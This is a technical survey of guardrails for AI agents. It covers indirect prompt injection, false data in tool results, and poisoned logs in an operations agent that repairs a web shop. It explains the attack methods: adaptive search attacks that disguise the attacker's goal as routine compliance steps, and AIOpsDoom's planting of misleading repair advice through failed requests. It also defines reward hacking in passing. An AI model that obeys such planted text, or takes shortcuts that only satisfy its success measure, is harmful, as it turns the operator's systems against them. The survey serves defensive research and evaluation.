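# Guardrails for AI agents under adversarial prompts, corrupted telemetry and manipulated environments

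## What an agent's guardrails read, and who can alter it

An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and works towards it in a loop, calling tools such as a database query or a shell command, reading what they return and choosing the next call. Companies use agents to write code, answer email, browse the web and run servers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of an agent that people check on it far less often than it acts. An error that a reader would catch in a chatbot's answer can therefore lead an agent to make a payment or delete a file before anyone looks. A guardrail is any mechanism, inside the model or around it, meant to prevent an agent's harmful or unauthorised actions.

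Every guardrail depends on material it reads, such as a web page, a log line, a proposed command or a list of permissions. An outsider who can write part of that material can steer the guardrail, often without breaking into any system.

### One agent and a broken web shop

Suppose the checkout of a web shop starts failing, and the operator asks an agent to find out why and fix it. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the usual cycle. An alert or an engineer's message activates the agent, which queries the shop's telemetry over several rounds and then submits a diagnosis and a repair for an engineer or another agent to carry out. Telemetry is the records a system produces about itself: logs (text records of events), metrics (numbers over time, such as requests per second) and traces (the path of one request through the shop's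 services).

The model only produces text. The code around it, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls the harness, does the rest. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the operator's request. The model's first output might be a request for the last fifteen minutes of the checkout service's error log. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests the list of recent software releases, finds one from an hour earlier, looks up the error message on the web and proposes rolling the release back. The harness runs the rollback, the error rate falls, and the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

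Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new prompt in OpenAI's coding agent begins with the entire previous prompt, and that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A line returned by the first log query is therefore still in the prompt when the model chooses a repair. If the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and this summary can keep a claim but lose the record of its source.

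By then the agent's context, meaning everything the model reads at once, has had many writers:

| What enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's developer |
| Request | The engineer on call, or an automatic alert, which outsiders can set off by causing errors |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool, including outside firms whose servers can change them mid-session |
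| Files and repair manuals | Staff, and anyone whose edits staff accept |
| Logs | The shop's software, which copies in text from customers' requests |
| Metrics and traces | The shop's software, though visitors shift the numbers by the traffic they send |
| Error messages | The failing program, often quoting the input that made it fail |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone allowed to post there |
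| Tickets and chat | Staff, and customers who file complaints |
| Memory and summaries | The agent, drawing on any of the above |

Logs contain text from outsiders even though a trusted tool delivers them. In an example from *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a July 2026 paper on investigating intrusions, whoever writes or requests a stored object chooses its name, and the cloud provider's log repeats that name. The paper therefore proposes dividing each record into fields the provider derived and fields the client supplied. Email fields can be divided the same way. The mail service generates the sender field and message ID, as *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out, while the writer chooses the subject and body. Untrusted data is any content an outsider can write or influence, whichever tool delivers it.

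### Why the model has no wall between instructions and data

Software flattens a conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that only these markers separate the parts of the sequence. The same attention mechanism processes the operator's request and a stranger's sentence in a log, and no part of the architecture treats them differently. Developers assign priorities to the markers and train models to follow those priorities, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

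Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never executes the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this kind of fix isn't available for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of the time is still exploitable, because attackers can search for the remaining 1%.

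Ignoring every instruction from outside would not work either, because tool documentation has to change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. In the web shop, the agent should follow a repair manual's instruction to pause payments before a rollback. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on its author and scope, and the agent often cannot determine either from the text alone.

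### Planted instructions and false data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's support chatbot to ignore its system prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will fetch, and the agent's user is innocent. The indirect form matters more for agents because they are built to fetch things. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is usually the adversary and wants content that the model's maker prohibits.

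False data can mislead an agent without containing any instructions, so a defence that looks for commands will miss it. For example, an agent that accepts a false log entry attributing an outage to the database version will still pursue the operator's goal, but will choose the wrong repair. Choi and colleagues study one variety of this attack, in which an attacker's text passes for a trusted record such as a sender's name. They class it as indirect prompt injection because it arrives by the same route as planted instructions, but they distinguish the two sharply because false data changes the facts the agent relies on rather than its task.

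Most of this research assumes an attacker with limited access. In Choi and colleagues' model, the attacker can post a comment or send an email that the agent later retrieves, but cannot alter the agent, the system prompt or the user's request, and the tools are assumed to be trustworthy. Shah and Kathrotia likewise rule out a compromised harness. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Pasquini and colleagues' attacker starts with only the target's public interface. Hofer and colleagues grant full knowledge of the prompt templates and tool descriptions, following the principle from cryptography that a design should remain secure even when it is public. They then vary whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only query it, and whether the attacker knows the exact task or just the kind of task. Most of these models do not cover a supplier who lies in a tool description,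 so good results under them provide no evidence about that case.

### Four places to put a guardrail

An **input filter** sits between the tool and the model. It reads each incoming piece of content, sometimes alongside the user's request, and blocks or cleans what looks like an attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists small classifiers such as PromptGuard and PIGuard, as well as PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions. An attacker has to write content that gets past the filter and still influences the agent. False data is harder to catch, since a wrong diagnosis in a log looks much like a right one.

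**Model training** builds the guardrail into the model by teaching it to follow the user and disregard orders found in data. StruQ and SecAlign are two fine-tuning methods that do this. Some developers instead add reminders to the prompt, repeating the user's request after every tool call or marking off tool results with special characters. Li and colleagues count these reminders as a separate category, but the reminders also rely on the model's ability to tell the user's instructions from data. The trained model reads the entire context, so any of the many parties that write to it can try to mislead the model about which text has authority.

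Later in the loop, an **action check** reviews a proposed tool call before the harness runs it. The reviewer may be a person, a rule or a second model; *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model in this position. This check is useful because a hijacked agent can do damage only through its tool calls, however the hijacking happened. But a reviewer can't tell from the words "roll back the last release" alone whether a rollback is the right repair. If the reviewer also reads the logs, it sees the same false line that misled the agent. Human approval has the same weakness, and Pasquini and colleagues have their attacker choose a harmful repair that resembles a common, valid one so that an engineer will accept it.

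**External enforcement** means permission or data-flow rules in ordinary code, which the model cannot override. The code reads the tool's name, its arguments and perhaps a provenance label, which records where each piece of data came from. Persuasive prose has no effect on it. An attacker must instead do harm with calls the rules permit, forge a label, or influence whoever writes the rules. Influencing the rules is possible more often than in older software. A phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who declares its permissions, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's proper permissions depend on what the user has just requested. A person or program has to derive them from a request such as "find out why checkout is failing and repair it".

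David C favours this fourth kind, and passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the web shop applied the rule strictly, the agent would have only a customer's rights as soon as it read a customer's words in the log, and could then repair nothing. Real systems apply looser rules, which leave gaps. In January 2026 the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex covered only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers had to enforce their own guardrails. Many apparent rules are only advice in the model's prompt, with no code to enforce them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that developers write for agents, which found that 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

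### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on which one a paper counts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% with one try at each goal to 80% with 25 tries.

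Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes with a defence switched on. Researchers measure it both without attacks (benign utility) and during them (utility under attack). In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model since replaced, with no added defence. It completed 83% of tasks without attacks and 50% under attack, while the attacker succeeded in 58% of cases. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

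An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or optimises against the particular defence under test. Hofer and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the text x_adv that maximises

P( y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv) )

where x_fixed is the part of the context the attacker cannot change, C places the attacker's text inside an email or document, and y* is the output the attacker wants. With the model's weights an attacker can follow gradients towards a solution. Without them, a second model can propose wordings, observe the agent's reactions and revise. The effort can pay off enormously. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built new attacks for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one reached 81%.

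### AgentDojo

CAISI ran those tests on AgentDojo, and so did a large part of the field. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each comes with working tools (74 in all), ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. A user task might be to pay a bill that sits in a file, and an attacker goal to send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives the number of test cases:

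| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 949 cases for a later version. Eight more goals in the workspace would produce the extra 320, and the US Department of Commerce records that the government's edition added goals there that the original project then adopted.

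The injected text goes into placeholders where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an incoming email. Each user task has a known correct sequence of tool calls, so the designers can put the placeholder in data the agent will fetch. Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the state of the simulated world before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *Render Before Reading*, which still used the benchmark in September 2026, points out that the code counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack even though the agent tried to obey the injection.

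Later users found faults in the benchmark. In some cases the injection overwrote details the agent needed, such as the amounts on the bill, so no agent could have finished the task. One check required exactly one new message in an inbox, so it failed an agent that sent the right message plus another. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired such cases, GPT-4o's utility under one attack, with no defense in place, rose from 61% to 72%.

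A deeper limitation is that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, by Li and colleagues' count, require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Repairing the web shop does require replanning, because nobody knows what the repair is until the agent has read the logs. Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, against 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's attacker goals are also all instructions, so Choi and colleagues had to extend the benchmark to test false data.

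## Input filters and models trained to ignore planted instructions

Suppose a customer of the web shop types an instruction to the agent into a form field, and the shop's software copies it into the error log. Some developers defend against this by marking or screening the text before the model reads it, and others by training the model to disregard instructions it finds in data. Until 2025, published tests of these defences often showed attack success rates near zero. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had attacked twelve such defences with methods adapted to each one, and had succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

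### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting requires no training. It puts untrusted text into a recognisable form, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey any instructions written in that form. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

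Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed adequately. The team advised against delimiting because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also noted that an attacker who learns the delimiting symbols can insert them too.

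Google DeepMind later tried spotlighting on emails by inserting a marker after every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases. If so, the protection depends little on the model recognizing where the text came from, and an attacker can look for wording that still works when broken up.

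### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier reads a piece of text and labels it as an attack or harmless, often with a confidence score. *PISmith* (2026) describes Meta's Prompt Guard as a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. It was trained on labelled examples of harmless prompts and known attacks. One version of the later release, Prompt Guard 2, has only 86 million parameters. PIGuard and a detector from the firm Protect AI are built the same way, and PIGuard adds a step to reduce false alarms. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor are commercial detectors for the same purpose.

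*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects planted instructions with a second model, fine-tuned to be easier to hijack. This model receives the incoming text along with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If it returns the key, the text is labelled "clean". If it doesn't, the text has probably hijacked it and is labelled "contaminated". Training alternates between searching for injections that would hijack the agent but still let the detector return the key, and updating the detector to catch them. In the paper's tests, the detector missed at most 7% of attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

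*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It uses a general-purpose model to check a tool result for an injected instruction and copy out any it finds. Ordinary code then deletes the matching passage, and the agent reads the rest. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, this cut the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo from 55% to zero. Nasr and colleagues did not test PromptArmor, but they cite it as an example of a defence tested only against generic optimisation attacks not tailored to it.

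When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it described classifiers that scan all the untrusted content its browser agent reads, including hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags something, the system adjusts the model's behaviour. A classifier can also use the model's internal activations as it processes a tool result, and researchers call this type a probe. Anthropic did not specify whether its classifiers are probes.

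### False alarms

Attacks are rare in most of what an agent reads, which makes even a good filter's alarms unreliable. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious documents but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million documents there are 100 malicious ones, and the filter catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes about 105 false alarms for each true one. In general, if p is the malicious share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

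false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

Shi and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several filters on AgentDojo. The last column below applies those rates to the same assumed case, in which 1 document in 10,000 is malicious.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 28.41% | 22.03% | 3,643 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 1,334 |
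| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 56 |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 20 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 7 |

DataSentinel raised few false alarms here, but it missed nearly half the attacks. The ratios also depend heavily on p. If 1 document in 100 were malicious, the filter in the worked example would raise about one false alarm for each true one.

Long tasks make the problem worse. An agent that reads 50 harmless tool results through a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, the agent may lose the one log line it needed. If it asks a person instead, that person will soon learn to dismiss the warnings, and Liu and colleagues expect developers to eventually abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms. Deleting only the suspicious passage,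 as PromptArmor does, makes each false alarm less harmful.

### Training the model to tell instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the model's input into two channels, one for the developer's prompt and one for data. Code in front of the model separates the channels with reserved tokens and strips imitations of those tokens from the data. Supervised training then combines normal examples with examples that have an extra instruction in the data, which the target answer ignores. In the paper's tests, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against this defence, but an optimised attack that used the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. Later work exploited this weakness.

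SecAlign keeps the two channels but trains on pairs of answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe, the data names an omelette, and someone has added a question about the origins of yoga to the data. The preferred answer, y_w, is the recipe, and the rejected answer, y_l, is about yoga. Training then minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where x is the attacked input, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the model before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the yoga answer to the recipe. About 90% of the training attacks in *SecAlign* (2024) simply append an instruction to the data, and the other 10% also fake an earlier reply, as if the first task were finished.

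*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 60% to 6%. The planted instruction had always come last in the training examples, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request. The team moved about half the planted instructions to the beginning of the data and had the original model write the training answers. Task completion rose to 84.5%, and AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 1.9% of the time.

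OpenAI's version has more ranks. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) place the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. They train the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher ones, and otherwise to answer as if the instruction weren't there. For web results, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the first. To simplify the problem, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate. The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted many kinds of attack it had not seen, but it also refused some harmless requests.

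A later OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, states the ranking formally. Let B be the set of acceptable responses so far and C_i the set that the next role down would allow. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that intersection is non-empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

A model therefore follows a tool's instruction only if a single response can satisfy both that instruction and every instruction ranked above it. Read literally, this rule doesn't block a planted instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the operator asks for a diagnosis and a log line contains an instruction to email a copy to a stranger, the agent can do both. The two instructions don't conflict unless a higher-ranked role has forbidden such emails.

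The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model. If the harness labels a stranger's text as the user's, that text gains this influence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities. Ten of their twelve targets defend against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks. All the attackers ran the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the promising attempts and revising them. They differed in how they revised:

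- The gradient attacker used the model's weights to work out which tokens to change. The team found this unreliable on text and used it only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that made five attempts per session, saw a score after each, and updated its own weights over many sessions.
- The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, eight versions at a time, while a critic model scored them from 1 to 10. It stopped after 800 queries.
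- The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack in this table is AgentDojo's standard template, and the last column gives utility without an attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
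| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Without access to MELON's design, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B. With access, it generated instructions that applied only during the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

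The remaining defences did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 5% under the fixed attack to 96% under search. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every StruQ case tested, mostly by making its text look like the system prompt. Its success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against DataSentinel, it redefined the task in wording that the detector classified as clean, and the hijacked model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

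Human entrants beat all 40 of the contest's challenges. In 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack tried, at least one human always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker, but the best individual also outperformed the search, at 75%.

The "above 90%" success rate describes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B much better than GPT-5 Mini, against which search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as placing special delimiters around *trusted* text, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text and had already advised against delimiters. The spotlighting result may therefore be weak evidence about how well datamarking or encoding works. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that all the filters substantially harm utility, but by their own figures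 Prompt Guard lowered Gemini's utility by only two points. Prompt Guard also barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack.

### Why the original tests misled

AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Any defence added to that model would have looked perfect on the fixed test. Fixed lists contain attacks that worked against earlier models, and developers of newer models have had time to train against them. Designers of defences often build and tune their systems with the same attacks, so the test measures how well the defence fits those attacks.

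Testing with a fixed list of attacks also means that each attack is tried only once. An attacker who gets 100 independent tries against a defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and feedback from each attempt improves those odds.

The attacks found by the search differed from those on the lists. Many presented the attacker's goal as a routine step required before the user's task, such as complying with a company logging rule. They never told the model to ignore its user, so they contained little of the hostile wording that the classifier was trained to detect. Repeating the user's request did not help either, because the agent treated the attacker's step as part of that request.

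Tests that vary an attack's wording but not its goal can miss another weakness. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had attackers aim for results close to a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement with the right room but the wrong starting time. Each attacker had three tries per sample and did not adapt to the model. On language tasks, at least one try succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B in 3.2% of samples when the goal was conventional and in 36.7% when it was a subtly wrong answer.

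Automatic scoring can also overstate an attack's success. In one run against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned high scores by repeating a string until the model echoed it, which doesn't test the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Training against attackers that adapt

Research on image classifiers had a similar history. Nasr and colleagues recall that training classifiers on a fixed set of altered images failed, and that lasting gains came only from searching for new attacks during training. Several groups have since applied that idea to language models.

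Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks from a model without safety training. For each task, the attacker writes a message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, reads the result and revises the message within a fixed budget. The final message becomes a training example. GPT-5-Mini answers it several times, and a short program checks each answer against the higher-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

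The team then paid 127 people to attack the trained model. Those who succeeded on the same challenge shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the trained model's answers lowered this to 7.1%. The assignments were the same types of task the model had trained on, mostly about keeping rules in a chat, so they show less about agents reading hostile tool results. The score on the test with injected tool results rose from 44% to 100%, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. When the team trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

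Other projects train the attacker as well. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker a head start so that the defender does not dominate from the beginning. *CoER* (2026) trains each side against current and earlier versions of its opponent, which should stop the defender from forgetting old attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) uses a tree search to combine and mutate attacks, and trains the defender on both clean and attacked conversations.

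Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, changed the training signal instead. A hijacked model often answers the user and the attacker in the same reply, and a single grade for the whole reply can't show which words were wrong. SecOPD grades every token. The model in training writes a reply z to an attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the same tokens as if the injection were absent:

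A_t = log π_frozen(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log π(z_t | attacked input, z_<t)

z_t is the token at position t, and z_<t are the tokens before it. A token that makes sense only because of the injection gets a low score, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. The team applied this to Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on SEP, a set of text tasks with planted instructions. The adaptive attacker was PISmith, which trains a new attacking model for each defence and had ten tries per example in this test.

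| Model | SEP, fixed attacks | SEP, PISmith | AgentDojo utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| One grade per reply (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 90.7% |

SecOPD trained only on simple, fixed injections, so the drop from 94% to 9% is evidence that a better training signal can partly replace adaptive attacks in training. It is the strongest result so far for training alone, but it comes from text tasks in which the attacker wants a particular phrase in the answer. On AgentDojo, where the attacker wants a tool call, Peng and colleagues ran only a fixed attack. It succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. That gap is weak evidence that SecOPD is better, because Chen and colleagues measured 2.2% for Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. No human attackers took part.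 After training, the model's reasoning also doesn't mention the injection, so a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of an attack may miss it.

### What a filter costs the attacker

Anthropic's tests of its browser agent show that filters can add protection to a trained model. Its in-house attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0% of its attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded when the model's training was the only safeguard. Older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but the improved ones, which have better classifiers and respond better when a classifier flags an attack, lowered it to 1.4%. However, the attacker combines techniques already known to work, which are the easiest kind for a classifier to learn, and Anthropic calls even a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

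A filter mostly delays a determined attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort, but a program can easily send 46 queries. Guo and colleagues' human attackers made more attempts per assignment on the trained model than on the original (52 against 33) but succeeded less often.

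The search attacker also saw the filter's confidence score and the agent's output after every attempt, which many real attackers can't. Someone who plants text in a complaint to the web shop sees neither, and each failed attempt may alert the operator. An attacker can avoid that risk by practising on a copy of the filter, which is easy when anyone can download it, as with Prompt Guard 2. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks. But a tampered log may contain only a false account of what went wrong, with no instructions, which leaves a filter for planted instructions very little to detect.

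## Poisoned logs and the agents that read them

When someone fails to log in to the web shop, its software records the failure and the username they typed. The username helps engineers work out what went wrong, but recording it also lets anyone who can make a request fail put their own words into the log. Pasquini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this "telemetry injection", and they built a tool, AIOpsDoom, to test how operations agents respond to it.

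### Why errors carry outsiders' text

The attacker in the study has no account on the servers and cannot edit stored logs or change which data the software records. The attacker can only do what any visitor can, such as request a page or submit a form. The attack can work only if that action produces a record that includes a field the attacker filled in.

Errors meet both conditions more often than successful requests do. Developers log failures in detail because they will need to reproduce them, so an error record typically contains the input that caused the failure, such as the username for a failed login, or the requested address and the browser's identifying text for a missing page.

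In older log injection attacks, the attacker adds line breaks or control characters to forge log entries or cut them short, often to hide an intrusion. Software can prevent this by enforcing the log's format. Telemetry injection passes a format check because the attacker only puts a sentence in the username field instead of a name. Earlier work on misleading automated network defences also assumed that the attacker already controlled part of the system, whereas AIOpsDoom needs access only to the public website.

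AIOpsDoom crawls the site to find every place that accepts input, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in those inputs. How much of the text reaches the telemetry depends on what the application logs. For every 100 requests, the tool left an average of 75 tainted records on a test social network, 22 on a hotel booking site and between 5 and 6 on an online shop. On the hotel site, it could taint only traces of requested addresses, where ordinary text is garbled because spaces and punctuation are encoded.

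### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker first learns from the site's public responses what software it runs, then chooses a repair that would weaken the site's security, such as going back to a database version with a known security hole. The planted text blames the site's errors on a plausible cause and recommends that repair.

The failing requests write the text into the logs, and enough of them set off the alert that activates the agent. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the alert went off after more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds. Some agents respond to support tickets instead, so an attacker who can file a ticket also controls when they run. Others inspect the system on a schedule, so the attacker only has to leave the errors in place and wait.

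In one run on the social network, the agent checked metrics such as memory use and dropped network packets in its first four steps. At the fifth step it opened the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It then submitted the attacker's explanation as the root cause and the attacker's repair as the fix. If an engineer or another agent carries out such a repair, the attacker can exploit the weakness it creates.

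The agent also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often did this. An engineer reviewing the proposal would find correct internal details supporting a false claim, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it looks.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

In reward hacking, an AI system takes a shortcut that satisfies its measure of success without doing the intended work, as when a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The shortcut is usually an accident of the task's design, but in what Pasquini and colleagues call adversarial reward-hacking, an attacker plants it deliberately. The agent has to find a cause and propose a repair, and the planted text offers both, so accepting it is the easiest way to finish.

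The text has two parts. The "lead" gives a cause for the errors, and it works best if it matches the errors the attacker has just produced. The "body" recommends a repair that would make sense if the lead were true. Neither part contains an instruction to abandon the operator's goal, but the body does recommend an action, so the attack falls somewhere between planted instructions and purely false data. It works largely because it closely resembles a line from a repair manual.

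The name is slightly imprecise because the experiments neither measured nor changed any reward. They showed that agents accept a ready-made explanation without checking it.

### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues ran their attacks in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates IT operations. They used its three applications and two of its agents, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash also supervises the workflow and uses lessons from past failures. Each agent ran on GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and on GPT-4.1 (April 2025). In each attack, the attacker tried to add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and goal five times on freshly installed machines.

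A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. The team checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors. The average success rate was 90%.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
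| Attacker's goal | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, security setting 88% |

Hotel booking was the hardest target because the agent often ignored the garbled addresses. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 failed hotel runs out of 60, which would put the attack's success rate at 78%. On the online shop, most failures happened because the agent had a lot of clean telemetry to read and never saw the planted text. GPT-4.1 more often noticed that a repair recommendation did not belong in a username field. Even so, Flash running on GPT-4.1 accepted the attacker's repair in 82% of trials. When the team had this combination inspect the systems without any alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

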